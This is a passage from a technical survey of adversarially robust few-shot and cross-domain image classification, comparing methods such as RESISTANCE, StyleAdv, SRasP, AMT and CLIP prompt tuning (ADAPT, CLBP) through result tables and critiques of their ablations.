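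Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks can fail badly, because the same feature may be in different places in the two networks. The copying keeps the two learners aligned. It also keeps them within ten steps of each other in the last phase of training, and over ten steps θ_u moves only about 10% of the way towards them. This is close to training one encoder on both losses while keeping a slow running average of its weights. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues don't report a direct test of this, which would train a single encoder with two heads on the sum of the losses.

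### Shared starting points and balanced learning rates

Two further components keep the learners from pulling in incompatible directions. PGD normally starts from random noise, but RESISTANCE keeps one starting perturbation δ₀ for each training class and improves it as training goes on. It looks for a single change that moves images of the class away from their average features in all three encoders:

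$$\max_{\|\delta_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{x}\sum_{g}\|g(x+\delta_0)-\mu_g\|^2$$

Here x ranges over the query images of the class, g ranges over the encoders with weights θ_s, θ_c and θ_u, and μ_g is the average feature vector of the class in encoder g. Both attacks start from this perturbation, and each refines it for its own learner in seven steps of size 2/255. The shared perturbation uses the class labels to group the images, but it does not target any class boundary.

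The other component slows down the more robust learner. It measures how much an attack changes each learner's predictions and divides the less robust learner's change by the other's to get a ratio κ. It then multiplies the more robust learner's learning rate by 1 − tanh(τ log κ). With the paper's setting of τ = 0.5, this factor simplifies to 2/(κ + 1), so if the more robust learner's predictions change half as much as the other's, its learning rate drops to two-thirds of the usual value. The comparison is imperfect because one learner's predictions cover five classes and the other's cover all the training classes, and the number of classes affects how large a change can be.

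### Results on familiar and unseen datasets

The table compares RESISTANCE with GR on 5-shot tasks, with natural accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack. Both methods use ResNet-12.

| Trained on | Tested on | GR | RESISTANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | CIFAR-FS | 66.99% / 50.91% | 74.83% / 58.76% |
| mini-ImageNet | CIFAR-FS | 60.86% / 42.03% | 64.13% / 50.26% |
| FC100 | FC100 | 46.12% / 30.98% | 51.69% / 34.66% |
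| mini-ImageNet | FC100 | 45.91% / 30.79% | 47.88% / 35.45% |
| mini-ImageNet | mini-ImageNet | 64.60% / 47.59% | 68.79% / 50.52% |
| CIFAR-FS | mini-ImageNet | 50.73% / 30.17% | 56.04% / 34.96% |

RESISTANCE scored higher on both measures in every row. On mini-ImageNet's own test classes, its robust accuracy was 2.93 points higher than GR's, but the ratio of robust to natural accuracy was 0.73 for both. The improvement there came from recognising more unattacked images, and there is no sign that RESISTANCE protected a larger share of them from attack.

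Its lead under attack was slightly larger when the training and test datasets differed. The lead grew from 7.85 to 8.23 points on CIFAR-FS tasks, from 3.68 to 4.66 on FC100 and from 2.93 to 4.79 on mini-ImageNet. Most of the advantage on unseen datasets was therefore also present when the training and test datasets were the same.

The effect of domain shift on RESISTANCE depends on the direction. On CIFAR-FS, training on mini-ImageNet instead of CIFAR-FS lowered robust accuracy by 8.50 points. Nearly all of this drop came from lower natural accuracy, since the ratio of robust to natural accuracy stayed at 0.78. On mini-ImageNet, training on CIFAR-FS instead of mini-ImageNet lowered robust accuracy by 15.56 points. The drop would have been 9.36 points if the ratio had stayed the same, so the other 6.20 points came from lost robustness. In this harder direction, RESISTANCE kept 69% of its robust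 accuracy, compared with 63% for GR.

With one labelled image per class, RESISTANCE again did poorly in that direction, with 38.55% natural accuracy and 21.65% under AutoAttack, less than two points above chance. After training on mini-ImageNet, it did much better on 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, with 48.04% natural accuracy and 36.54% under AutoAttack.

The results at other perturbation limits fit the idea that the similarity learner helps most against weak attacks. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks under AutoAttack, RESISTANCE led GR, a class learner, by 5.9 points at 4/255 but only 3.2 points at 12/255. On CIFAR-FS, the lead shrank from 8.4 to 4.9 points. However, RESISTANCE differs from GR in more than the added similarity learner, so other differences may also contribute to its lead.

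Training two learners took 16.9 hours on mini-ImageNet, compared with 10.7 for GR. A single-step attack with extra random noise reduced the two-learner time to 5.3 hours and lowered 5-shot accuracy under AutoAttack only from 50.52% to 50.35%. According to the supplement by Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, these faster runs did not use the shared starting perturbations, though the main paper gives the impression that they did. If the supplement is right, the shared perturbations had very little effect on mini-ImageNet.

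### Labels, averaging or capacity

RESISTANCE has much better ablations than TROBA, and they give a rough idea of where its gain comes from. All the ablations use 5-shot tasks from CIFAR-FS and a ResNet-12.

| Training | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| One class learner | 60.22% | 45.84% |
| Two similarity learners, weights merged | 69.63% | 46.33% |
| Two class learners, weights merged | 67.37% | 51.17% |
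| One of each, predictions averaged | 67.80% | 51.73% |
| One of each, features joined end to end | 72.06% | 32.83% |
| One of each, a new encoder imitates both | 71.30% | 54.85% |
| One of each, weights merged, no other components | 68.12% | 53.07% |
| RESISTANCE | 74.83% | 58.76% |

Merging two class learners, with the labels unchanged, raised robust accuracy by 5.33 points over a single learner. Some of that gain probably comes from the running average, which also helped Subramanya and Pirsiavash's linear baseline, but the table has no result for a single learner with a running average.

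Replacing one of the two class learners with a similarity learner added another 7.59 points, if the pair of class learners also had the shared starting perturbations and balanced learning rates. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues do not say whether it did. If it didn't, it should be compared with the mixed pair that also lacked those components, which scored 53.07%, and changing the labels added only 1.90 points. The change of labels could therefore account for the largest part of the gain or a fairly small part.

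The result for the encoder trained to imitate both learners suggests that the labels contribute to robustness. This encoder was 9 points more robust than a single class learner, even though it averages no weights. But the gain could also come from learning from two trained teachers, and there is no matching result for two teachers of the same kind.

The other components also matter on this dataset. RESISTANCE had 56.20% accuracy under AutoAttack without the shared starting perturbations and 55.72% without the balancing of learning rates. Adding the support images to the class learner's training data lowered robust accuracy to 56.60%, for reasons that remain unclear. Several of these differences are as large as the smaller estimate of the labels' effect.

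Simply joining the two sets of features gave high natural accuracy but was the worst way to combine them under attack. The head fits clean support images, so it may rely on the features that best separate those images, even if an attacker can easily change some of them. The attacker could then succeed by disturbing only part of the joined features.

Capacity is a less likely explanation. A class learner with the larger ResNet-34 was still about 5 points less accurate than RESISTANCE under AutoAttack. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues count 12.4 million parameters for RESISTANCE and 21.8 million for ResNet-34. A single ResNet-12 with the layer widths they give has about 12.4 million parameters, so their figure for RESISTANCE covers only the encoder used at test time. Training adjusts two such encoders, or roughly 25 million parameters, so ResNet-34 is larger only at test time. The pairs of identical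 learners also had as many parameters as the mixed pair.

If the labels help, they probably do so by changing where the boundaries lie. Both learners train on the same source classes, so any distinction the class learner makes could also appear in some task for the similarity learner. The ablations test only new classes from CIFAR-FS, and Dong, Koniusz and colleagues tested only the complete method across datasets, so it is unknown which components produced the higher robust accuracy on unseen datasets.

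## Simulating unseen domains during meta-training

AQ, GR and RESISTANCE perturb training images because an attacker may perturb the test images. Other methods train few-shot learners in much the same way to prepare them for unfamiliar datasets, with no attacker at test time. Researchers call both kinds of training adversarial because both search for changes that raise the network's loss and then train the network to handle them.

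Defending against attacks and simulating unseen domains call for different image changes and different tests. A defence has to withstand the worst change within ε, so the relevant measure is robust accuracy. A simulated domain should resemble something another dataset might contain, so the changes can be much larger than ε and can affect all the images of a task alike. The simulation succeeds if it raises natural accuracy on the new dataset.

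### Harder tasks

Wang and Deng (2021), in *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification via Adversarial Task Augmentation*, treat an unseen domain as a shift in the distribution of tasks. They look for weights that do well on the worst distribution 𝒯 within a distance ρ of the source distribution 𝒯₀:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{D(\mathcal{T},\mathcal{T}_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[L(T;\theta)\big]$$

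D is the Wasserstein distance, the cost of turning one distribution into the other. L is the ordinary meta-learning loss on the queries.

No one can search through all the distributions within ρ, so Wang and Deng replace the limit with a penalty for moving away from the original task. They then drop the penalty as well and simply stop the search early. In practice, the method takes 5 or 10 steps of gradient ascent on the images of a training task:

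$$X_i = X_{i-1} + \beta\,\nabla_X L\big((X_{i-1},Y_0);\theta\big)$$

X contains every pixel of the support and query images, and the labels Y₀ stay fixed. The network then trains on the altered task in place of the original. The updates to X resemble those of PGD, but they use the gradient itself instead of its sign, and no projection keeps the pixels within ε of their original values. Wang and Deng tried two penalties on the distance between original and altered features, and neither helped.

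For 30% to 50% of the tasks, they also pass all the images through the same random filter before the ascent. This changes textures but leaves shapes recognisable. The ascent also improved accuracy without the filter, but by less.

Three kinds of learner were meta-trained on mini-ImageNet with a ResNet-10 encoder and tested on eight other datasets. One learner, GNN, treats the images of a task as points in a graph and passes information between them. On 5-shot tasks, task augmentation raised GNN's average natural accuracy from 56.78% to 60.89%. Its accuracy rose from 83.12% to 90.59% on photographs of crop diseases and from 43.70% to 49.14% on cars. On chest X-rays, the change from 23.87% to 24.32% was within the margin of error.

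Tian and Gao (2021) take a similar approach in *Improving the Generalization of Meta-learning on Unseen Domains via Adversarial Shift*. They train a small layer to rescale and shift an encoder's features, producing tasks that are hard for the learner.

### Harder styles

At CVPR 2023, Fu, Xie and colleagues, in *StyleAdv*, moved the perturbation from the pixels to the style of an image. Each block of an encoder outputs a set of channels, and each channel is a grid of values covering the image. The style consists of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every channel. To give a feature map F a new style, one standardises each channel and then applies the new values:

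$$F_{\mathrm{adv}} = \sigma_{\mathrm{adv}}\,\frac{F-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

For example, a channel with the values 2 and 4 has mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Changing the mean to 5 and the standard deviation to 2 turns the values into 3 and 7. The second position still has the higher value, so the pattern stays the same while the overall level and contrast change.

To find a difficult style, StyleAdv takes one FGSM step on the two statistics:

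$$\mu_{\mathrm{adv}} = \mu+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\mu L_{\mathrm{cls}}),\qquad \sigma_{\mathrm{adv}} = \sigma+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\sigma L_{\mathrm{cls}})$$

The loss L_cls comes from a classifier over all the source classes, not from the few-shot task. The algorithm draws ε at random from 0.8, 0.08 and 0.008. These values are in feature units, so they can't be compared with a pixel limit such as 8/255. The attack goes through three blocks in order, so each block after the first starts from features that the attack has already altered.

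The outer loop then minimises the sum of four losses: the few-shot loss on the original features, the same loss on the altered features, the difference between the two sets of predictions, and L_cls. The network therefore still trains on the original images, whereas task augmentation replaces them.

The table gives natural accuracy on 5-shot tasks for networks trained on mini-ImageNet with a ResNet-10 encoder and the GNN learner. The last column covers SRasP, a style method from 2026.

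| Target dataset | No augmentation | Task augmentation | StyleAdv | SRasP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX (X-rays) | 25.27% | 24.32% | 26.07% | 27.33% |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 43.94% | 44.91% | 45.77% | 51.82% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 83.64% | 83.75% | 86.58% | 89.61% |
| CropDisease | 87.96% | 90.59% | 93.65% | 94.90% |
| CUB (birds) | 62.25% | 66.22% | 68.72% | 69.98% |
| Cars | 44.28% | 49.14% | 50.13% | 53.07% |
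| Places | 70.84% | 75.48% | 77.73% | 78.57% |
| Plantae (plants) | 52.53% | 52.69% | 61.52% | 60.96% |
| Average | 58.84% | 60.89% | 63.77% | 65.78% |

The unaugmented GNN scores two points higher here than in Wang and Deng's tests. Task augmentation gained 2.05 points over this baseline instead of 4.11, so its measured benefit depends partly on who trained the baseline.

StyleAdv's average gain was 4.93 points. To test whether style was the best target, Fu and colleagues attacked pixels or features instead and kept the rest of the method the same. Average accuracy was 61.14% with pixel attacks, 62.08% with feature attacks, and 63.77% with style attacks. Adding random noise to the style reached only 59.83%, so most of the gain depended on choosing the style changes adversarially.

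### Style perturbation in 2026

Li, Fang and Xue (2026), in *SRasP*, argue that style attacks make training unstable because images contain regions largely unrelated to their class. Their method takes random crops of each image and keeps the two on which the classifier does worst, which are often mostly background. It computes a style gradient for each crop and for the whole image, then multiplies each crop's gradient by its cosine similarity to the whole image's gradient.

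This multiplication reverses any crop gradient that points against the whole image's gradient and shrinks any that is nearly unrelated to it. The algorithm averages the results, adds 0.1 times the average to the whole image's gradient, and takes the sign of the sum. Because this weight is so small, the crops mainly influence channels where the whole image's gradient is weak.

SRasP was about two points more accurate than StyleAdv on average, although slightly less accurate on Plantae. Much of its gain comes from two additional loss terms. One makes the predictions for the crops agree with those for the whole image, and the other pushes the perturbed features away from the original ones. In the ablation, adjusting the gradients raised average 5-shot accuracy from 62.07% to 62.81%, and adding the two loss terms raised it to 65.78%. Choosing the worst crops instead of random ones added 0.8 points.

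A pretrained encoder improved accuracy more than any of these methods did. Fu and colleagues also applied StyleAdv to ViT-small, an image transformer pretrained on the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K with DINO, a method that needs no labels. With class prototypes as the head, average 5-shot accuracy was 72.44%, 8.67 points higher than with ResNet-10. Accuracy rose from 68.72% to 95.82% on birds but only from 26.07% to 26.97% on X-rays. SRasP averaged 74.17% with the same transformer.

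### Why these gains do not show resistance to attack

The main results for task augmentation, StyleAdv and SRasP are all natural accuracies rather than accuracies under PGD, so they are no evidence that the networks resist an attacker. Fu and colleagues make a similar distinction, listing AQ among the methods for defence and StyleAdv among those for visual shift.

Training on difficult styles with StyleAdv gave a DINO transformer essentially no protection against changes to pixels. *Mixture of Adversarial LoRAs* (Yang, Liu and Wei, NeurIPS 2024) attacked the transformer with 10-step PGD at ε = 4.5/255 on ten datasets. Its average robust accuracy was 23.59% on 5-shot tasks and 14.11% on 1-shot tasks, compared with 23.51% and 13.54% for the same transformer after ordinary meta-training. Both 1-shot figures are below chance.

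A likely reason is that a style attack on a block with 64 channels can change only 128 numbers, each of which applies to the whole image. A PGD attack can change tens of thousands of pixel values independently, so it can produce many patterns that a change of style can't.

Task augmentation perturbs individual pixels and might give some robustness as a side effect. But it has no fixed ε, and Wang and Deng report no test under attack, so its published results don't show whether it does.

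### AMT and its pool of LoRAs

Yang and colleagues aim for both higher natural accuracy on new domains and resistance to attack. Their method, adversarial meta-tuning (AMT), starts from a pretrained transformer and trains several small additions to its weights, called LoRAs.

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a trainable update to a frozen weight matrix W. The update is the product AB of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W + AB. If W is 384 by 384, A could have 8 columns and B 8 rows, giving 6,144 values to train instead of 147,456.

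An ordinary LoRA update starts at zero. AMT instead initializes AB from a singular value decomposition of the pretrained matrix W, which writes W as a sum of simple matrices. Each has an input direction and an output direction (the singular vectors) and a strength (the singular value). AMT moves the eight strongest into AB and freezes the remainder as W_res. At the start, W_res + AB equals W, and training then adjusts the most influential parts of W.

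Each training step for one LoRA works as follows.

1. Sample a task and attack its query images with two steps of PGD, at the ε assigned to this LoRA.
2. Move A and B a very small distance in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Compute the gradient at these altered weights, and use it to update the original A and B.

For A, steps 2 and 3 are

$$\delta_A=\eta_1\nabla_A L(A,B),\qquad A\leftarrow A-\eta_2\nabla_A L(A+\delta_A,\,B)$$

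and B has the same update. Yang and colleagues describe this as perturbing the singular values and vectors, because A and B initially contain them. No attacker could do this at test time. The purpose is to find weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, which Yang and colleagues expect to transfer better to new domains.

The loss has the same form as in TRADES, with a weight of 6 on the term that compares predictions on clean and attacked queries.

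AMT trains four LoRAs separately, with the perturbation limit ε set to 0.01/255, 0.1/255, 6/255 and 8/255. The two smallest limits allow changes of at most a tenth of one brightness level, so those LoRAs train on practically clean images. Only the other two LoRAs in the pool train against substantial attacks.

### Merging the LoRAs for a new task

For a new task, AMT tries each LoRA on the clean support images. Let C_i be the average cosine similarity between a support image's features and its own class prototype under LoRA i, and V_i the same for the prototypes of the other classes. The LoRA's weight in the mixture is proportional to

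$$\exp\big(-\beta\,[\,1-\lambda C_i+(1-\lambda)V_i\,]\big)$$

so LoRAs that keep classes compact and far apart get more weight. AMT keeps the two with the highest scores, scales their weights ζ_i to sum to one, and uses the matrix W_res + Σζ_iA_iB_i. Finally, it removes the weakest singular values of this matrix. The merged network classifies queries by the nearest prototype, without any gradient steps on the new task.

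In a 1-shot task, C_i equals 1 for every LoRA because each class has only one support image. The choice then depends only on how dissimilar the encoder's features are for the five images. The rule does not measure robustness for any number of shots, because it uses only clean images.

Yang and colleagues also chose the constants β and λ and the share of singular values to keep separately for each target dataset, using five validation tasks from that dataset. Tuning therefore relied on data from target domains that were unseen during meta-training.

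### Natural and robust accuracy on nine new datasets

Yang and colleagues meta-trained on ImageNet's training classes and tested on Meta-Dataset, which contains ImageNet and nine other datasets. A reviewer had wanted this benchmark for AQ. The table gives natural and robust accuracy on 5-shot tasks. All results use the DINO transformer, and robust accuracy is measured under the 10-step PGD attack at 4.5/255.

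| Test dataset | Ordinary meta-training | StyleAdv | AMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.71% / 36.12% | 74.51% / 29.76% | 81.35% / 44.69% |
| Omniglot | 78.77% / 15.29% | 80.22% / 25.35% | 88.47% / 65.01% |
| Aircraft | 56.56% / 8.22% | 58.78% / 8.91% | 61.73% / 25.10% |
| CUB (birds) | 92.23% / 41.93% | 87.60% / 34.06% | 93.12% / 58.51% |
| Textures | 79.92% / 40.56% | 78.67% / 40.22% | 80.34% / 47.82% |
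| QuickDraw (sketches) | 76.16% / 2.53% | 75.57% / 1.98% | 79.59% / 41.72% |
| Fungi | 76.98% / 23.14% | 73.80% / 23.99% | 80.04% / 37.70% |
| Flowers | 96.61% / 45.27% | 96.18% / 50.66% | 96.99% / 68.54% |
| Traffic signs | 74.66% / 4.32% | 71.99% / 5.03% | 80.85% / 33.41% |
| MSCOCO (everyday objects) | 71.77% / 17.75% | 63.93% / 15.89% | 74.56% / 29.84% |
| Average | 78.44% / 23.51% | 76.12% / 23.59% | 81.70% / 45.23% |

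AMT was more accurate than ordinary meta-training on every dataset, with and without an attack. Its average robust accuracy was 21.72 points higher. About one point of that gain comes from higher natural accuracy, and the rest comes from the ratio of robust to natural accuracy, which rose from 0.30 to 0.55.

The abstract reports gains of up to 12.92% in natural accuracy and up to 49.72% in robust accuracy. Both are percentage-point differences on Omniglot, which was already the easiest dataset to defend in the AQ experiments. On the eight datasets in the StyleAdv table, AMT raised average 5-shot natural accuracy by only half a point over ordinary meta-training, from 72.85% to 73.35%. SRasP reached a slightly higher 74.17%, even though it was meta-trained on the much smaller mini-ImageNet.

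With one labelled image per class, AMT's robust accuracy averaged 28.09%. It was below chance on aircraft (11.72%), MSCOCO (17.67%) and fungi (19.74%).

### How strong the attack was

These robust accuracies are not comparable with those of AQ or GR, because the attack was much weaker. The perturbation limit was 4.5/255 instead of 8/255, and each of the ten steps covered a tenth of it, so a pixel value can reach the limit only if all ten steps go in the same direction. Goldblum and colleagues' 20 steps could together cover five times their limit. Under the weaker attack, even the undefended transformer kept 45.27% accuracy on flowers.

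Yang and colleagues also tested larger limits on 1-shot tasks. At 8/255, AMT's robust accuracy averaged 15.01%, compared with 4.43% for the undefended network, and was above chance on only two datasets, Omniglot and flowers. Five-shot results at this limit might be better, but the 1-shot results show no useful robustness on most of the datasets.

The AutoAttack evaluation used a transformer with adversarial pretraining and an ε of 4/255. On 1-shot tasks, robust accuracy was 31.00% with AMT and 17.14% with ordinary meta-training. This is good evidence that AMT helps an already robust encoder. The result does not verify the PGD scores in the table, which come from a different network.

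The choice of baselines is a more serious weakness. StyleAdv represents earlier adversarial few-shot methods in these tests, but it was not designed as a defence. AQ trained on the same transformer would have been the obvious comparison, and without it we can't tell how much of AMT's robustness comes from its new components.

### Pretraining, pool and perturbations

Most of AMT's natural accuracy comes from pretraining. The table lists average 1-shot accuracy on Meta-Dataset as components are added. The first row appears to be the DINO transformer without meta-training.

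| Configuration | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretrained transformer | 59.19% |
| With ordinary meta-training | 60.35% |
| With attacks on the query images | 60.92% |
| With the pool and merging as well | 61.38% |
| With weight perturbation as well | 63.22% |
| With removal of weak singular values (full AMT) | 65.16% |

The pretrained transformer was already 39 points above chance, and all the later steps together added 6. Its pretraining may also have included some of the test classes, in which case those classes were not unseen. AMT also improved three other pretrained transformers by 4.6 to 6.4 points, so its gain in natural accuracy does not depend on DINO.

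How much of AMT's gain comes from the pool depends heavily on what replaces it. Within AMT, perturbing the weights and removing weak singular values each added almost two points, while the pool and merging added less than half a point. Other tests suggest that the pool matters more. A single LoRA trained at a limit of 3.5/255 had 58.54% natural accuracy, lower than ordinary meta-training. Accuracy was 62.01% with four LoRAs at that same limit, 63.70% with four that each trained on a random mixture of limits, and 65.16% with four at separate limits.

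Merging also works better when it is selective. Without the removal of singular values, averaging the weights of all four LoRAs gave 60.97%, compared with 63.22% for the rule based on the support set.

The robust accuracy, by contrast, depends on the adversarial loss term. When Yang and colleagues set this term's weight to zero, robust accuracy fell from 28.09% to 13.80%, about the same as without AMT. Natural accuracy fell only from 65.16% to 63.85%, still 3.5 points above ordinary meta-training. Pretraining, the pool and weight perturbation evidently do not produce robustness unless the network also trains on attacked images. Raising the term's weight from 6 to 8 increased robust accuracy to 35.95% but lowered natural accuracy by 1.2 points.

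The pool and the weight perturbation may still make training on attacked images more effective, but their contribution to robustness is unknown because the ablation of the separate components measures only natural accuracy.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on attacked support images at test time. This raised the ordinary meta-trained transformer's robust accuracy on 1-shot tasks from 13.54% to 26.41%, close to the 28.09% AMT reached without fine-tuning. On 5-shot tasks, the fine-tuned ordinary transformer reached 34.75%, while AMT with the same fine-tuning reached 51.32%. A similar defence had barely helped an ordinary MAML network. The pretrained transformer may adapt better, but it also faced a much weaker attack. The Meta-Dataset comparison does not include the effect of adversarial fine-tuning on clean-image accuracy.

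## Few-shot prompts for pretrained vision-language models

AMT meta-trains its pretrained transformer, but much recent work skips meta-training and starts from CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million image-text pairs to give the image and text in each pair similar embeddings. Researchers then train only a few prompt vectors on adversarially perturbed images.

Prompt learning raises the same question as meta-learning: whether robustness learned on some classes and images carries over to others. It is not itself meta-learning, because the training algorithm samples no tasks and has no outer loop that evaluates the model after it has adapted. The approach is popular because adversarial training of a whole vision-language model takes a great deal of compute, and because CLIP can build a classifier for a new class from its name alone.

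### A classifier made of text

To classify an image x, CLIP's image encoder produces a feature vector z(x), and its text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into an embedding t_c for each class c. The probability of class c is

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{\cos(z(x),\,t_c)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(z(x),\,t_j)/\tau}}$$

so the text embeddings do the work of a linear head's weights. Prompt tuning replaces the words "a photo of a" with learned vectors that all classes share. Adversarial prompt tuning, or APT, learns these vectors on images that PGD has attacked.

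APT freezes the image encoder, so most of the robustness has to come from the encoder, and ordinary CLIP has hardly any. Many experiments start instead from TeCoA, a version of CLIP whose image encoder was adversarially fine-tuned, normally on ImageNet.

"New class" also means something different here. Researchers usually split a dataset's classes in half, learn the prompt from labelled images of the base classes, and test it on the new classes using only their names, with no support images. The model chooses among all the new classes instead of among five.

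### ADAPT's target and decoy prompts

In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (August 2026) described how APT fails on new classes. During training, the loss on attacked images stayed flat for base classes but rose for new ones. They attribute this to the prompt learning a shortcut, in which it recognises patterns that the attack leaves on base-class images but that don't help on other classes. ADML seems to have learned a similar shortcut with FGSM.

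They illustrate this with two invented features. The first reflects the meaning of an image and the second is a shortcut. The two base classes have their centres at (1.5, 3) and (−1.5, −3). Both classes have the same spread, so the best linear classifier has weights in the direction (1, 2) and relies mostly on the shortcut. In the new images, the shortcut changes sign, so the first centre moves to (1.5, −3). Its score is now 1.5 − 6 = −4.5, which puts it in the wrong class. Weights of (1, 0) would have classified the centres correctly in both the base and the new images.

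Their method, ADAPT, learns a target prompt for use at test time and a pool of decoy prompts meant to absorb the shortcuts. Each training step has three parts.

1. Attack the training images with PGD, using the target prompt as the classifier.
2. Pick one decoy at random and train it to classify the attacked images while moving away from the hand-written prompt.
3. Train the target prompt on the same attacked images while keeping it close to the hand-written prompt and at right angles to the decoy.

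If t_H, t_d and t_t are the class embeddings from the hand-written, decoy and target prompts, and bars denote averages over all classes, the two losses are

$$L_{\mathrm{decoy}} = L(x_{\mathrm{adv}},t_d,y)+\alpha\cos(t_d,t_H)$$

$$L_{\mathrm{target}} = L(x_{\mathrm{adv}},t_t,y)+\beta\,\|t_t-t_H\|_1+\lambda\cos^2(\bar t_t,\bar t_d)$$

The last term is the orthogonality loss, which is zero when the two average embeddings are at right angles.

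Chen and colleagues prove a limited guarantee for new classes. They split each image's features into a semantic part and a shortcut part, and assume that the hand-written prompt's embeddings lie entirely in the semantic part. If the target prompt stays close to the hand-written one and every class embedding contains little of the shortcut part, the target prompt's error on new classes is at most the share of images that the hand-written prompt doesn't classify correctly by a certain margin. The guaranteed accuracy therefore can't exceed the hand-written prompt's. The orthogonality loss also doesn't ensure that every class embedding contains little of the shortcut part, because it constrains only the average over classes, where opposite shortcut directions can cancel out.

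### New classes and the hand-written prompt

The hand-written prompt is also the most informative baseline. For new classes, the table gives natural accuracy and robust accuracy under 100-step PGD at ε = 4/255, averaged over ten datasets. The learned prompts were trained on 16 labelled images per base class. ADAPT-M is a version that also inserts learned prompts into the image encoder, and FARE is another adversarially fine-tuned CLIP.

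| Image encoder | Hand-written prompt | APT | ADAPT | ADAPT-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, ViT-B/32 | 38.08% / 14.90% | 26.63% / 9.83% | 35.03% / 14.41% | 37.80% / 16.45% |
| FARE, ViT-B/32 | 51.84% / 20.95% | 40.20% / 13.49% | 48.32% / 20.31% | 50.41% / 25.74% |
| TeCoA, ViT-L/14 | 54.09% / 40.04% | 44.68% / 32.47% | 50.26% / 38.01% | 54.21% / 40.83% |

ADAPT was much better than APT on new classes, but slightly worse than using no learned prompt with all three encoders. Its gain over APT was mostly a recovery of performance that APT had lost. Under attack, ADAPT-M beat the hand-written prompt by 0.8 to 4.8 points. With the smaller TeCoA encoder, its lead was 1.55 points under PGD and only 0.61 under AutoAttack. Replacing that encoder with the larger one gained 25 points without any learned prompt.

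Learned prompts clearly improve accuracy on base classes, which have labelled images. With the smaller TeCoA encoder, ADAPT raised natural accuracy from 44.51% to 60.04% and robust accuracy from 14.62% to 27.48%, averaged over 11 datasets.

The scores only partly support the shortcut explanation. Over the same 11 datasets, APT lowered robust accuracy on new classes from the hand-written prompt's 16.14% to 10.96%, and natural accuracy from 42.16% to 30.13%. If the ratio of robust to natural accuracy had stayed the same, robust accuracy would still have fallen to 11.53%. So about nine-tenths of the loss looks like ordinary overfitting to the base classes, which would reduce accuracy on unattacked images by the same proportion.

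The ablations support the same conclusion, though the orthogonality loss does seem to protect robustness specifically. Removing the term that keeps the target close to the hand-written prompt lowered ADAPT's robust accuracy on new classes from 15.65% to 12.54% and its natural accuracy from 38.98% to 34.14%. Removing the orthogonality loss lowered robust accuracy nearly as much, to 13.16%, but natural accuracy only to 37.52%.

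Chen and colleagues also looked for the two parts in CLIP's features for DTD, a dataset of textures. They used adversarial training to find a component that helps on base classes, then classified images using only that component or only the remainder. On new classes, the component had 10.65% robust accuracy and the remainder 14.98%, which fits the idea that the component transfers badly. However, the complete features had 18.48% in the main experiment. If both experiments used the same encoder and ε, removing the supposed shortcuts lowered robust accuracy on new classes, so the component must also contain something useful for them.

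### From ImageNet photographs to sketches

To test ADAPT across domains, Chen and colleagues learned prompts from 16 images of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and evaluated them on four ImageNet variants, which keep the classes but change the kind of image. ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs, ImageNet-Sketch drawings, ImageNet-A photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them, and ImageNet-R paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The attack was again 100-step PGD at 4/255. Each cell gives natural and robust accuracy.

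| Test images | Hand-written prompt (TeCoA) | APT | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (source) | 40.11% / 10.14% | 41.06% / 12.02% | 41.34% / 12.02% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 33.11% / 7.49% | 33.67% / 9.09% | 34.24% / 8.92% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 17.59% / 7.24% | 18.22% / 7.87% | 18.56% / 8.22% |
| ImageNet-A | 4.04% / 0.28% | 4.19% / 0.36% | 4.21% / 0.36% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.52% / 12.51% | 37.04% / 13.29% | 38.65% / 13.87% |
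| Average of the four variants | 23.07% / 6.88% | 23.28% / 7.65% | 23.92% / 7.84% |

ADAPT had the highest average natural accuracy (23.92%) and robust accuracy (7.84%) of the five methods tested. These were 17.42 and 4.18 points lower than on ImageNet, but the ratio of robust to natural accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.33. On average, the new domains made images harder to recognise without making correct answers easier to attack. ImageNet-A was an exception, with a ratio of 0.09. Its robust accuracy of 0.36% is no better than guessing among its 200 classes.

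The learned prompts added very little to these scores. TeCoA's encoder reached 6.88% with the hand-written prompt, APT added 0.77 points, and the decoys added another 0.19.

The advantage of the decoys disappeared when the classes changed too. On ten other datasets, the ImageNet prompts averaged 11.70% robust accuracy with APT and 11.72% with ADAPT, compared with 10.85% for the hand-written prompt. ADAPT's scores ranged from 45.27% on Caltech101, which contains everyday objects like those in ImageNet, to 1.14% on aircraft models.

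### CLBP's loop between image and text

APT and ADAPT use the same prompt for every image, whereas CLBP, a method from May 2026, makes a different one for each. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), who present CLBP in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, argue that an attack separates an image from its matching text, and that each can help correct the other. CLBP keeps both of CLIP's encoders frozen and trains two small networks to pass information between them.

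1. The text encoder embeds "a photo of a …" for every class. These embeddings are the starting point, which the paper calls the semantic anchor.
2. One small network turns the class embeddings into visual prompts, extra inputs that enter the image encoder along with the image.
3. The other small network turns the resulting image features into a shift of the text prompt, and the text encoder computes new class embeddings for this particular image.
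4. The new embeddings produce new visual prompts, the image encoder runs again, and CLBP compares its output with the new class embeddings.

CLBP does this for 32 randomly altered views of each image. It then averages their class scores, giving more weight to views whose features agree with those of other views.

After training on ImageNet at ε = 1/255, CLBP averaged 59.99% natural accuracy and 52.77% robust accuracy under 10-step PGD at the same ε across ten datasets. Excluding ImageNet, its average robust accuracy was 52.14%. The best competing method that learns prompts in training reached 24.37%, and the best test-time defence reached 49.71%.

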